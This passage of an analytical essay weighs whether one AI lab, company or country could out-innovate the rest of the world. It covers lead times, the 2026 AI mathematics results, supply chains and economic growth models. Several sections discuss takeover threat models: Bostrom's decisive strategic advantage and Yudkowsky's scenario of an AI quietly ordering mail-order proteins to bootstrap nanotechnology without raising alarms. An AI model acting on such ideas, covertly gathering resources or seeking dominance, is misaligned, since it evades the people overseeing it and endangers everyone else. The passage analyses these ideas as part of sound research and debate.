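| The leader at once, its rivals six months later | 30 months | 6 months |
| Only the leader | 54 months | 10.8 months |

The leader keeps pulling away only in the last case. After another year, the gap would be 102 months and the lag more than 20 months. When the rivals follow six months later, the leader gains on them only during those six months. When everyone speeds up at once, the lag shrinks because rivals can make up the old difference in a fifth of the time.

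A constant lag is harder to interpret if the pace of progress keeps rising. Suppose the pace doubles every six months and the leader is six months ahead. The leader then always moves twice as fast as any one follower, and the gap in progress between them doubles every six months, even though the lag stays at six months. So a lab could out-innovate each of its rivals indefinitely while they made the same progress six months later. Whether it also out-innovated all of them combined would depend on how many rivals there were and how much they shared.

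### Bostrom's argument from past races

Bostrom used the lags between projects to argue that one project might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. If the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence took days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before anyone else began. If it took decades, many projects would rise together. If it took months or a few years, the result would depend on how far apart the projects were.

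Bostrom estimated how far a runner-up usually lags by looking at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The runner-up was about 49 months behind with the atomic bomb, 36 with the hydrogen bomb and 60 with missiles that carry several separately targeted warheads. In satellites, human spaceflight and intercontinental missiles, the lag was between one and four months. He concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical, even when the follower has spies and published research to learn from.

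He then gave an example of how a modest lead of six months could be decisive. Two projects each need a year to go from human-level AI to superintelligence. Each takes nine months to reach the crossover, after which the AI mainly improves itself. The leader reaches superintelligence in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom compared them to two cyclists on a hill, where the gap widens as the first passes the top and speeds downhill.

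The example works because the lead is longer than the explosive last phase. If the lead were two months, which is closer to the lags between the best released models in early 2026, the follower would reach the crossover in month 11, a month before the leader finished. The leader might still win, but it would face a rival whose system was also improving itself. If the last phase took only two weeks, a two-month lead would again be enough. The argument therefore depends as much on the speed of the explosion as on the size of the lead.

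In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, KatjaGrace (2014) replied that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world is probably improving about as fast as the project. This is a good reply if the project mostly uses outsiders' discoveries, but a weaker one if its own staff make most of the improvements and keep them secret. In the same discussion, Christiano agreed that a very fast change in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it took everyone by surprise. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

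Bostrom's examples also give Hanson's side some support. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union and did not take over the world, although some prominent people urged it to threaten or launch a first strike. Nuclear projects also needed rare materials and special factories, while a follower in AI can rent computers and download a model. But Bostrom noted that a follower can fall too far behind to benefit from the leader's work, much as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front.

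### Kokotajlo's argument for a slower rise

Christiano expected the future to resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted this picture but argued that there was still at least a 30 per cent chance that one project could take over the world if it chose to. He reasoned that at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about a decade. If everything happens 10 times as fast, a three-year lead should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. At 100 times the speed, a lead of about four months should be enough.

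The project Kokotajlo describes uses every public discovery and hides its own, so it knows more than any single rival even though the rest of the world discovers more in total. This is a serious challenge to anyone who finds Hanson's conclusion reassuring, because one project could still become powerful enough to dominate the others even if Hanson is right that no project innovates faster than everyone else combined.

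The project has to keep its lead for several years. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery and expertise from leaving the country, but Kokotajlo thought one company could guard its secrets better than a whole economy. He did not expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research. He also thought investors would support a project that sold little, since DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year.

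Christiano objected that selling technology brings in money for more research, so a project that sold nothing would fall behind projects that sold their technology. In a fast-growing economy, investors who could afford to support such a project one year might be too poor to do so the next. Kokotajlo was persuaded that this was a problem for private companies, but replied that a government could tax the growing economy and spend the money on a secret project. Christiano accepted that a major country might pull ahead in this way.

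Kokotajlo later found a more basic mistake himself, explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, they are like identical cars speeding up one after another as they join a motorway. The distance between them grows, but a car that started three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research moves every project forward equally, and the lead in time shrinks.

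Suppose that AI research produces 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 secret ones, which puts it three years ahead. If research speeds up tenfold and nearly all the new ideas are public, those 300 ideas give it a lead of less than four months. It would need about 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead, which is the lead Kokotajlo thought it would need to win at that faster pace. He concluded that his original argument was wrong, though he still thought one company might gain a decisive lead if it did about 30 per cent of the important research at the start.

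His correction depends on most research staying public, and the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed gave several reasons to doubt that it will. If each leading lab came to rely mainly on its own unpublished work, a lag of a few months would last, and the gap in ability would widen as all the labs sped up.

Even a short lead could be dangerous if a rival expected it to become decisive. Scott Alexander, in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, imagines that the United States is on course to reach superintelligence three months before China, and that China considers attacking American data centres to prevent this. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since written a plan called "AI 2040", which he discussed with Lawfare. In it, the United States and China are very open with each other about their AI research so that neither feels it has to race. His own correction implies that such openness would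 also shorten the leader's lead, because the leader would have fewer secret ideas.

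## The mathematics results of 2026 as a test

Comparisons between AI labs mostly rely on benchmark scores and on figures the labs publish about themselves. Mathematics has a more public record, because mathematicians have kept lists of famous open problems for more than a century and anyone can look up who solved which ones in 2026. It is also the first field in which a few AI labs may have outpaced everyone else.

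### How much faster

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that AI systems and mathematicians had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year brought four.

Counting mentions measures a problem's fame, which is only loosely related to its difficulty. But an older data set also suggests a very slow pace before AI. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* uses a list of conjectures found on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020, and estimates that a notable conjecture has a half-life of about 100 years, so the share still open after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/100). At that rate, it would take about 56 years to resolve 32 problems out of 100. AI Impacts warns that biases probably distort its estimate, but even if it is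 wrong by a factor of five, problems were resolved more than twenty times as fast as usual in the last six months.

djbinder found no evidence that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, even though a computer can search for a single case that breaks a general rule. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of the results that people had produced over the past decade.

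The 32 problems include everyone's results, so one lab would have had to solve at least 17 of them by itself to out-innovate all the others combined on this list. OpenAI is the obvious candidate because it published 372 results from an unreleased model on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that these include apparent proofs of 90 of the "top 500" open problems. That ranking is ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), for which language models compared pairs of problems by importance. At AI Impacts' rate, mathematicians would have needed nearly 30 years to resolve 90 problems out of 500.

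OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27 per cent as settling special cases. Within four days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

OpenAI outpaced mathematicians working without AI. But the rest of the world, including rival labs, now has AI too. Whether OpenAI has pulled ahead of them depends on who else could have produced the same results.

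### Who contributed

The exponential time hypothesis was the conjecture that any method for solving 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In late October, OpenAI announced that the hypothesis was false and published a faster algorithm, and Anthropic soon published its own. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release, so Anthropic did not get it from OpenAI's paper.

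*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, reports that by 28 October two outside researchers, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had each posted a simpler proof that gave a slower algorithm. They were quick because the labs had already published the answer. In the two-pool model, *b* is the share of a lab's work that outsiders can use. For this result, it rose from close to zero to close to one when the labs published.

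The VP ≠ VNP conjecture states that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute a matrix's permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. The determinant is easy to compute, even though its formula differs from the permanent's only in having minus signs where the permanent has some of its pluses. Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released another about four hours later. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

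The two labs also reach different bounds, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. A polynomial such as *n*³ equals e^(3 ln *n*), so e raised to any exponent that grows faster than ln *n* eventually exceeds every polynomial. Anthropic's exponent grows like (ln *n*)^(4/3) and OpenAI's like (ln *n*)^(5/4). Anthropic's result is therefore slightly stronger, and it is unlikely that either lab copied the other.

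Four hours is probably too short to find such a proof, write it up and translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so OpenAI very likely had its proof already. But we can't tell from the release dates how long each lab had had one. A lab with a finished proof has a strong reason to publish as soon as a rival does, because it gets little credit for coming second by a month. The discoveries could have been a day or several weeks apart. One lab may also have heard that the other had solved the problem, and so known where to use its computing power.

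The Yang–Mills existence problem is whether the kind of quantum theory physicists use for the strong nuclear force makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. OpenAI proved that it does, and a committee of five experts led by the physicist David Gross reviewed the work. The statement *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 25 November 2026) states that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited".

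This complaint about fairness also affects how we should read the totals. In a count of resolved problems, whoever takes the last step gets all the credit. If people had built most of a proof over forty years and an AI system finished it, the problem would still count as solved by AI.

The committee had to write stronger tests of OpenAI's claim because the theorem OpenAI first offered as the test was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. OpenAI's submission passed the stronger tests.

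The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, proved it. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system, running copies of a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day. The company names several mathematicians whose ideas the proof uses. In August, four theorists had proved the conjecture's prediction for a special case, and they have since written an exposition of the full proof.

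Hanson could cite this proof as a case of an outsider finding what a lab had missed. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, was surprised that OpenAI's October release did not include the problem, since he assumed OpenAI had tried it. But he does not know how much the startup's system added to the model. If it added a lot, outsiders can still contribute even when a lab has the best researchers. If the model did nearly everything, Anthropic could have found the proof by asking the model itself. Either way, Anthropic could have refused to let the startup use the model.

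### Small groups and large communities

The October release is hard to reconcile with Hanson's view that a small group will lose to a large community. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so if the failures cost as much as the successes, the whole effort cost $0.4 million to $4 million, less than a large university mathematics department spends in a year.

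One can answer that the model drew on the mathematical community through the papers it had learned from. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his, and two papers that relied on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The proofs also depend on Lean and its large public library of definitions and theorems, most of which volunteers wrote. This reliance on other people's work fits Hanson's second premise well.

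His conclusion still doesn't follow, though, because the labs may need only what mathematicians have already published. If every mathematician outside OpenAI had stopped work in September, OpenAI would presumably still have solved most of the same problems in October. Outsiders can keep a project from pulling ahead only if they keep supplying things it needs, and past papers are available even to a lab that plans to stop publishing.

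A lab that relied on old papers might eventually run out of ideas to recombine. Researchers disagree about how close that limit is. 张 quotes Tom Gur, a Cambridge computer scientist, as saying that the VP ≠ VNP result goes far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before. Fortnow's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), written three weeks before that result, predicted that solving P versus NP would need new techniques that AI won't find on its own. P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. After seeing the November proofs, Aaronson felt for the first time that a solution was not far off.

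The October results are also weaker evidence about large teams of copies than their number suggests. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that almost every one came from a single agent given a single prompt. Separate problems are easy to divide among agents, so the parallelisation penalty hardly applies. Building a better AI model requires thousands of changes that have to work together, and agents that each prove a theorem alone have not shown that they can coordinate such changes.

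### One lab or several

OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the exponential time hypothesis and proved VP ≠ VNP. If one lab had pulled far ahead, its rivals should have been unable to match its best results. Both labs used the same published mathematics and the same proof checker, and presumably similar training methods. This is what Hanson's fourth premise predicts, at least for the leading labs.

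Anthropic and OpenAI did not match all of each other's results. Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers, on 20 November. OpenAI's October release included the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximately best solutions to many practical problems. On 24 November OpenAI also settled how fast the work of multiplying two large matrices has to grow with their size. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had not expected that proof to be much easier than P versus NP. A rival might have needed days or a year to match any of these results, and nobody can tell which, because proving a theorem again earns little credit.

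People outside the labs also contribute, usually with AI. The Algorithmic Bridge recounts that in July 2026, days before OpenAI published its first ten results from the Astra model, two individuals announced refutations of conjectures that were 30 and 153 years old. Aaronson mentions a proof about quantum computing that Yupan Liu found with AI's help. It would have been one of the top results in its field in 2025, but by November 2026 it attracted little notice. Anderson (2026) observes in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* that anyone can now paste an open problem into a public model such as Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra, add a few words of encouragement and wait an hour or two.

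If two labs solve problems at the same rate and outsiders solve any at all, neither lab is ahead of everyone else combined. If OpenAI solved 60 problems, Anthropic 30 and everyone else 20, with no overlap, OpenAI would lead the rest by 60 to 50. But if Anthropic released a model as good as OpenAI's and its total rose to 45, OpenAI would trail by 60 to 65. One strong rival is enough to undo the lead, although the two labs together would still be far ahead of the rest of the world's mathematicians.

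The published results could make the labs look closer together than they are. Aaronson is "virtually certain", based on several sources, that labs are holding back at least one major result about breaking codes, though he does not know exactly what it is. OpenAI also shared much less about its methods than about its theorems. Leech and colleagues found that it had released the prompts for only ten of the 372 results, along with summaries of the model's attempts. Rivals can't learn from the published proofs how to build the model that found them.

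### Why mathematics suits AI

A proof needs no physical experiment, and a computer can check it, so an AI company can let a model fail thousands of times at little cost. OpenAI's model succeeded on about 9 per cent of the problems it tried. That rate is extraordinary for famous open problems, but it would be ruinous if each attempt needed an expensive experiment. If testing an idea for a better AI model took a $1 million training run, 4,000 attempts would cost $4 billion.

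Leech and colleagues found that 42 per cent of the October results had a full Lean proof, and that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The Yang–Mills committee had the same difficulty, since a computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions but not that the definitions are the ones physicists meant. Mathematics at least has exact definitions to compare, whereas in most sciences it is much harder to say what would count as an answer.

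Labs also have more reason to share theorems than to share AI research. A company that proves a famous conjecture gains prestige only by publishing, and the *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026) accuses labs of racing to claim results before their competitors. A new training method, however, is worth more to a company if it stays secret. The quick spread of results in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that discoveries about AI will spread as quickly.

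Some problems in other sciences may, like those in mathematics, be limited only by people's ability to reason and compute. MICDE's *The Scientific Challenge Atlas* is a project to map them. Its organisers suspect that these problems make up a meaningful fraction of the important unsolved ones, but note that nobody has yet studied the question systematically.

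## From leading AI research to outpacing the whole economy

If Hanson's claim is only about the AI field, a lab that out-innovated all other AI developers combined would prove it wrong. If his claim is about the whole economy, the lab would also have to improve medicines, batteries, crops and machine tools faster than everyone who now works on them. Mathematicians can make progress with little more than time to think, but most innovators also need materials, machines and customers.

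### From software to factories

People who think one project could outpace the rest of the economy imagine that its AI first improves AI software until it is better than the best human researchers. The AI then speeds up every other science, and the discoveries bring better chips, cheaper energy and factories that need few workers. The project has to complete all these steps before anyone catches up, or the growth will be spread across the world economy.

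The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects the first two steps to be complete by 2030. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and that automated research will then produce AI at least as good as the best experts in every field. Daniel Kokotajlo expects the step into the physical world to take only months. In his scenario, as Luisa Rodriguez describes it, superintelligent systems convert car factories to make robots, much as governments converted factories to make weapons in wartime.

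Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the total research effort of AI systems is growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. To fit a century of technological progress into ten years, research effort would have to rise about 600-fold in that time, after allowing for duplicated work and for ideas becoming harder to find. The paper conservatively projects a ten-million-fold rise in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

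The calculation assumes that research consists only of thinking. Forethought accepts that drug trials, slow experiments and scarce equipment would slow progress, but it thinks the margin is large enough to make up for these delays. Advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could raise the average rate of progress even if medicine didn't advance at all. AI researchers could also reuse old data and spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the experiments they still had to run.

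The point about averages supports a claim about the world better than a claim about a single project. If the world makes a century of progress in software and none in metallurgy, its average is still high. But a project can't make its own chips if it lacks any one of lithography machines, pure chemicals, steady power or a trained workforce. Forethought is also forecasting how fast the whole world will advance, and that forecast could be right even if many firms and countries share the gains.

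At each step, the project needs things that other people own:

| Step | What the project must get from outsiders |
|---|---|
| Better AI software | Chips, electricity and money |
| Faster progress in other sciences | Laboratories, instruments, samples and patients for trials |
| Better chips, energy and manufacturing | Factories, toolmakers, minerals, land and skilled workers |
| Staying ahead throughout | Secrecy from suppliers and customers who handle its products |

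### What labs buy today

By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $100 billion a year, according to Benjamin Todd in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). That equals about 0.08 per cent of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year. This figure overstates their share, because world output includes only the value each firm adds, and the labs pay much of their revenue to the companies that supply their computing power.

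The two labs' sales would have to double more than nine times to equal half of world output. Customers would then have to spend $60 trillion a year on AI, which they could earn only in a very large economy outside the labs. A project that depends on sales therefore can't far outgrow its customers.

Labs also rely on other people's savings. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies, which build many of the data centres that labs use, were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year, three times the two labs' combined annual revenue.

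AI companies also depend on their suppliers, as the market for memory chips shows. The market research firm IDC estimates that AI takes up about half of the world's memory-chip capacity, according to figures Android Authority reported in December 2026. AI companies can evidently outbid phone and computer makers, but three manufacturers make most of these chips and receive the higher prices.

In his 2008 list of what makes competitors unequal, Hanson allowed for this effect, since a winner's suppliers also gain. If a lab spends 60% of its revenue on computing power and its sales rise by $10 billion, its suppliers receive another $6 billion. They can use the money to develop better chips and build larger factories, then sell the chips to the lab's rivals.

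A lab can do some of this work itself, but it usually ends up depending on other suppliers instead. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips but relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture them, and TSMC relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML.

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill separate the feedback loops by how much of this supply chain they involve. In the first, AI improves AI software, which one company could do with the chips it already has. In the second, AI also improves chip design, which brings in the firms that design and make chips. In the third, AI also builds more chips, which requires mines, power stations and construction. They expect power to be most concentrated if the software loop alone is enough for an intelligence explosion, and more widely spread if the other two are needed. The software loop is the easiest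 for a single lab to keep to itself, but it also directly contributes the least to the rest of the economy.

### Ten million researchers

The two-pool model can also be used to compare a lab with human researchers in every field. The lab's 200,000 copies, each working at ten times human speed, count as about 2 million researchers. Forethought estimates that there are roughly 10 million human researchers worldwide. UNESCO counted the equivalent of 7.8 million full-time researchers in 2013. *How many people in the world do research and development?* calls that figure an undercount because it leaves out most countries.

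With ten million researchers outside and λ still at 0.4, the lab's speed relative to the rest of the world would be:

| Researcher-equivalents inside the lab | Both sides sealed off | Lab reads everything and shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 0.53 | 1.08 |
| 10 million | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| 20 million | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| 200 million | 3.3 | 3.4 |

The workforce that made the lab 3.4 times as fast as other AI developers would make it only about half as fast as the world's researchers if neither side could use the other's work. If the lab could read everything the outsiders produce, it would be slightly faster than they are, but it would lose about half its speed without their work. To match the world's researchers on its own, it would need the equivalent of 8 million more researchers, or 800,000 more copies running at the same speed. To be twice as fast as them, it would need the equivalent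 of about 57 million researchers in total.

These numbers are large but not out of reach. Chan and colleagues' central estimate was that one lab could run 20 million researcher-equivalents, enough to beat the rest of the world by about a third. If Hanson's conclusion depended only on the number of researchers, it could be wrong even as a claim about the whole economy.

But the model makes this look easier than it would be. It assumes that a copy is as good at breeding wheat as a plant breeder and has a field to grow it in. It counts only professional researchers, though many improvements come from engineers, mechanics and farmers. The lab would also have to take its copies off AI research to use them elsewhere. Finally, the model assumes that nobody else has copies. If other developers had the equivalent of 11.3 million researchers, as in the earlier example where everyone had copies, a sealed-off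 lab with 2 million would progress at only 0.39 times the outside rate.

A lab could also compete in only some fields. Suppose the world's researchers work in ten fields, with a million people in each. The lab could put all its researcher-equivalents into two of those fields, a million in each, and match the rest of the world there. That could make it extremely rich and powerful, especially if one of the fields was weapons or chips, but it would still depend on outsiders for everything else.

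### Nanotechnology and mail-order proteins

In "Total Nano Domination", a post of 27 November 2008 that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky considered how a project might stop needing suppliers. He observed that Engelbart's team had to buy its chips from Intel and its electricity from a power company. The team could not make either better or cheaper, so its improvements could compound only in the work it did itself. Advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, could change this. Atoms of the same kind are identical, so the environment would be full of what he called "perfectly machined spare parts", and a factory that could make solar cells could supply its own power.

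Yudkowsky also gave reasons why nanotechnology alone might not put anyone far ahead. Machines would gradually become able to copy themselves. A factory might make 90 or 99 per cent of its own parts and still need an expensive computer chip from elsewhere, so several countries could approach full self-copying together. Even a group that achieved it a week early would have to design weapons, or some other means of control, before it could use its lead. He thought the hardest part would be engineering and debugging, work that already requires millions of programmers in computing.

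Yudkowsky's main worry was that races become less stable as each competitor does more for itself. Today, a laboratory that makes a battery 50 per cent better has to wait for someone to build a factory, which gives rivals time to respond. If machines could rebuild everything at once, the same improvement could cause a military crisis within minutes. He then added emulated researchers who think 10,000 times as fast as people. Fifty minutes is almost a year to them, so a group that got a 50 per cent speedup fifty minutes before its rivals would gain about half a year of extra research.

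Hanson replied on 2 December in "Whither Manufacturing?". He thought people had generalized too much from the personal computer, which replaced large shared machines, and he saw no general law that production becomes more local. Large plants often make things more cheaply. When a plant processes bulk materials, its output grows with its volume, but its cost grows roughly with its surface area. A plant with a thousand times the output then costs only about a hundred times as much, or a tenth as much per unit. Small local plants save on transport and can offer more variety, so the balance of advantages varies by product.

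Hanson also distinguished automation from self-sufficiency, since different groups could each automate one stage of production and ship parts to one another. Yudkowsky answered that computers didn't work this way, because a typical machine did its own calculations rather than sending hard ones to distant specialised processors. That was a fair description of 2008, but people now send most of their AI requests to distant data centres full of specialised chips. Computing has become less local, a trend Hanson said was already under way.

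They then argued about how much an AI would need to order from outside. Hanson pointed out that if manufacturing isn't local, an AI will find it harder to build what it needs in secret. Yudkowsky replied that laboratories already ordered custom proteins by mail, and that a smart AI could do the same without raising an alarm. Hanson doubted that a few mail-order proteins would be enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky asked why not, since ribosomes, which assemble proteins in cells, are already fairly general molecular factories and can make more of themselves.

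Ribosomes show that tiny self-copying factories are possible. But as Hanson said, Yudkowsky's scenario requires a week-old machine to know how to turn a few proteins into an industry stronger than the rest of the world's. A small order of proteins is enough only because the AI has already made nearly all the necessary discoveries without a laboratory. The example therefore shows how a project that had already out-innovated the world might use its knowledge, but not how it could get so far ahead.

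Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, also puts this kind of manufacturing in the last of three phases of industrial growth. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce themselves, and finally machines build with atomic precision. In the first phase, a project would need more help from outsiders than it does now.

### Whether a country or a company could outgrow the rest

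Davidson has examined the economic side of the question in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can use its output to build more workers, who produce more output. He models this with an economy whose growth rate is proportional to its size:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is the economy's starting output and *k* sets how fast it grows. Suppose one country starts with 60 per cent of world output and the rest of the world with 40 per cent, and the two sides neither trade nor copy from each other. By the time the leader's output has grown tenfold, its share has risen to 86 per cent.

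Under the same formula, an economy that starts small falls far behind. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If it went alone while everyone else traded as a single bloc, its share would fall below 5 per cent by the time the bloc had grown tenfold. Davidson concludes that a country or alliance needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest this way. He thinks the United States might pass that threshold, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the American economy grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would rise from 25 to 73 per cent.

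No country makes everything it needs, but Davidson doubts that dependence on trade would stop a determined leader. Suppose ending trade cut output everywhere by two-thirds. An economy would recover in about 19 months if it doubled every year, or in 11 days if it doubled every week. A leader could also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

Davidson finds it harder to answer the objection that others will copy the leader's technology. In his example, American AI tells German workers how to use German factories to build better robots. If several AI companies compete for this business, the Germans may keep most of the profit. Even if an AI company with a monopoly takes most of the profit, the robots are in Germany, where they can build more robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable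 sales. Davidson thinks the United States could outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort like this, and he is unsure whether it would make that effort.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks it overestimates how many secrets would leak. If AI does all the research inside a data centre, no human employee knows the secrets and no human spy can get a job there. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months. But this assumes that nobody attacks the country or cuts off its trade, so it would still need outsiders to be willing to do business with it.

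The country with the best AI may not have the fastest-growing industry. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to advanced AI and still become industrially dominant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that these states might do so by reinvesting more of their output or by ignoring environmental rules.

Davidson's article ends by considering a single company, which would first need a monopoly on the best AI and then have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else before the monopoly ended. The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital, so the company couldn't just buy half of it. If it started with $1 trillion of equipment that could reproduce itself every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If each doubling took two months, it would have only about $23 trillion over the same nine months.

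He originally doubted that capital would double that fast, because he expected it to double about once a year soon after AI could do all human work. At that rate the company would need almost nine years, even if nobody else's capital grew. He later added that the company might first use its lead to make its AI far better than human, which would make faster doubling more plausible. He still considers the outcome unlikely, though "strikingly plausible". A company could also own most of the world's equipment without out-innovating the world, for example by building a million copies of the same factory without improving the design.

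### The tasks that are hardest to automate

Many economists doubt that growth could become this fast, because the tasks that machines do worst hold back the rest. William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that a string quartet still needed as many players as it had a century earlier, even though factories had become more productive. When one industry improves much faster than the others, its products get cheaper and people spend more of their income on everything else. Farming is now about 1 per cent of the American economy, largely because farmers became so productive.

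In the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones, essential tasks limit output across the whole economy, just as they limited what copies could do inside a lab. If machines do a share *s* of all tasks at no cost, and people move to the remaining tasks, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *s*). Automating half of all tasks can therefore at most double output. Davidson's company needs its capital to grow 512-fold, which would require machines to do at least 99.8 per cent of the work if its human workforce stayed the same size.

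History fits this picture fairly well. Computing has become many millions of times cheaper since 1950, yet average income in the United States has kept growing at about 2 per cent a year. But computers still needed people for most jobs, and the limit in the formula disappears if machines can do every task. So the economists' argument is strong if a project's AI does only research, but much weaker if the project also has robots that can mine, build and repair.

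Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu think the second kind of automation matters most. They ran Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, which aims to automate all work. They told Patel in April 2025 that they doubted there would be an intelligence explosion but expected the economy to eventually double every year or two. Besiroglu compared the term "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion, because it singles out one of many things that improved together.

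They therefore expect the kind of growth Davidson does, but from a different source. In Davidson's account, a lab first builds superhuman researchers, who then transform industry. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to spread through ordinary jobs, with the extra output paying for more machines, data and infrastructure. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett discuss whether superhuman researchers or the automation of everyday work will transform the economy. If it is the automation of everyday work, one project is unlikely to outpace the economy, because it would have to work through millions of other firms.

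Forecasts of how soon this will happen have varied widely. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil then expected AI to take at least 30 to 35 years to drive substantial economic growth, while Barnett expected 10 to 15. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, the speakers joked that their view that growth could reach 10 per cent a year by 2035 would seem insanely high to economists and insanely low to AI researchers. At that rate, the economy doubles about every seven years. One speaker also would not have been very surprised if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis within five years, and Anthropic released a proof of it in November 2026. Anyone can use a proof on the day it appears, whereas growth of 10 per cent requires many firms to change how they work.

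Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in November 2026. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026) reports that Erdil saw about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance at more than 50 per cent. They disagree mainly about whether better software alone can keep speeding up AI research when the supply of chips and outside data is roughly fixed. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident that it can. Kokotajlo thinks AI research will more likely than not be fully automated in 2027, and that today's weaknesses, such as how much data models need to learn, will then quickly disappear.

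Those weaknesses matter more outside AI research than within it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030. But he says it is "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 could already do all office work, because models still lack basic abilities to learn. Progress in AI research could therefore be much faster than progress in most other jobs, at least for a while.

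Erdil now expects full automation sooner than he used to, with a median date of 2040. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots will be able to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Even if he is right, such robots would be far from able to build and run a chip factory.
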